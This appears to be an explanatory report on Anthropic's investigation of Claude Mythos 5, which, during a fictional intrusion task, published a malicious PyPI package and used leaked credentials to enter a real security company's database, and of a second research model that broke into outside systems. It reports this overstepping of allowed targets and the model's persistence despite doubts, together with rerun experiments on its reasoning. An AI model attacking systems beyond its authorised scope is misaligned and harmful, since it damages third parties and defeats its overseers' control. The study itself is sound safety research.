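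The most worrying incident involved Claude Mythos 5. Its task was to break into a fictional company, and it tried to do so by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to get into a security company's database.

In July, Anthropic concluded that this was closer to an operational failure than a fault in the model's behaviour. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, so it seemed to have attacked real targets by mistake. By September, Anthropic had withdrawn that conclusion and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model had written. It had the full transcript, including the reasoning and tool results, and could still run the model, so its researchers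 were able to test the explanation in several ways.

| What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|
| Read the original reasoning | The model called new evidence a sign of the real internet for 1% of its actions and part of a simulation for 72%, and didn't address the question for the rest. |
| Showed the same tool results, one at a time, to new copies of the model | The copies judged that 79% came from real systems. |
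| Added evidence that the internet was real, just before the model committed to its plan, and reran it | The model acknowledged much more often that the target might be real (88% of reruns instead of about 11%), but went ahead about as often as before (around 45%). |
| Stated outright that the target was live on the public internet | The model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. |
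| Reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch | It stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder came immediately before its next step, and in 40% if the reminder came three steps earlier. |

The second test shows that the model could tell whether the evidence came from a real system. The comparison with the original run isn't quite fair, because the researchers put that question directly to the copies but not to the original model. But the original model called most of the evidence simulated, so the difference isn't only that it left its view unstated. The reruns are stronger evidence, because they changed one thing at a time and measured what the model did. They show that doubts about the simulation had little effect on its actions, which the July explanation would not predict.

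The researchers also stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had decided to upload the package, it acknowledged this in up to 88% of its answers. The rate later fell to between 5% and 25%, then almost to zero after the model first compacted its history into a summary. After a second compaction, the rate rose back to about 40%. The contents of the summaries may therefore have changed the model's answers, although the experiment didn't test this separately. Telling the model that its reply was a private note also raised the rate of acknowledgement, from 13% to 27%.

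The model's activations added less evidence. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model wrote that its environment was simulated, natural language autoencoder descriptions of its activations suggested that the environment was real. These descriptions can be false, so Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence that the model had unstated doubts.

In another incident, an unreleased research model broke into several outside systems, recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When the researchers reran it from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases, so the original outcome may have been lucky. Someone who read only the transcript could conclude that the model behaves well once it realises its mistake. Even a complete record can't show how likely the outcome was, because it contains only one of the many ways the run could have gone.

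The reruns only approximated the original situation. The researchers couldn't let the models attack real companies again, so in the longer reruns another Claude model made up the tool results. Most reruns also began partway through a transcript, so the model may have continued partly because it could see its earlier actions. Other AI models graded most of the results, and the researchers couldn't check all the grades by hand.

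Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis. It also agreed to give METR, an independent research organisation, access to transcripts and staff. Outsiders can read the model's reasoning and judge the evidence, but they would also need the weights to recompute its activations.

Even with access to Anthropic's training data and earlier models, the researchers could not find a single root cause of the biased reasoning, and there may not be one. Such reasoning did appear in training transcripts, but it didn't become more common as training went on. In a separate test, adding more exercises designed to teach good behaviour reduced it, which suggests a remedy but doesn't explain where the problem came from.
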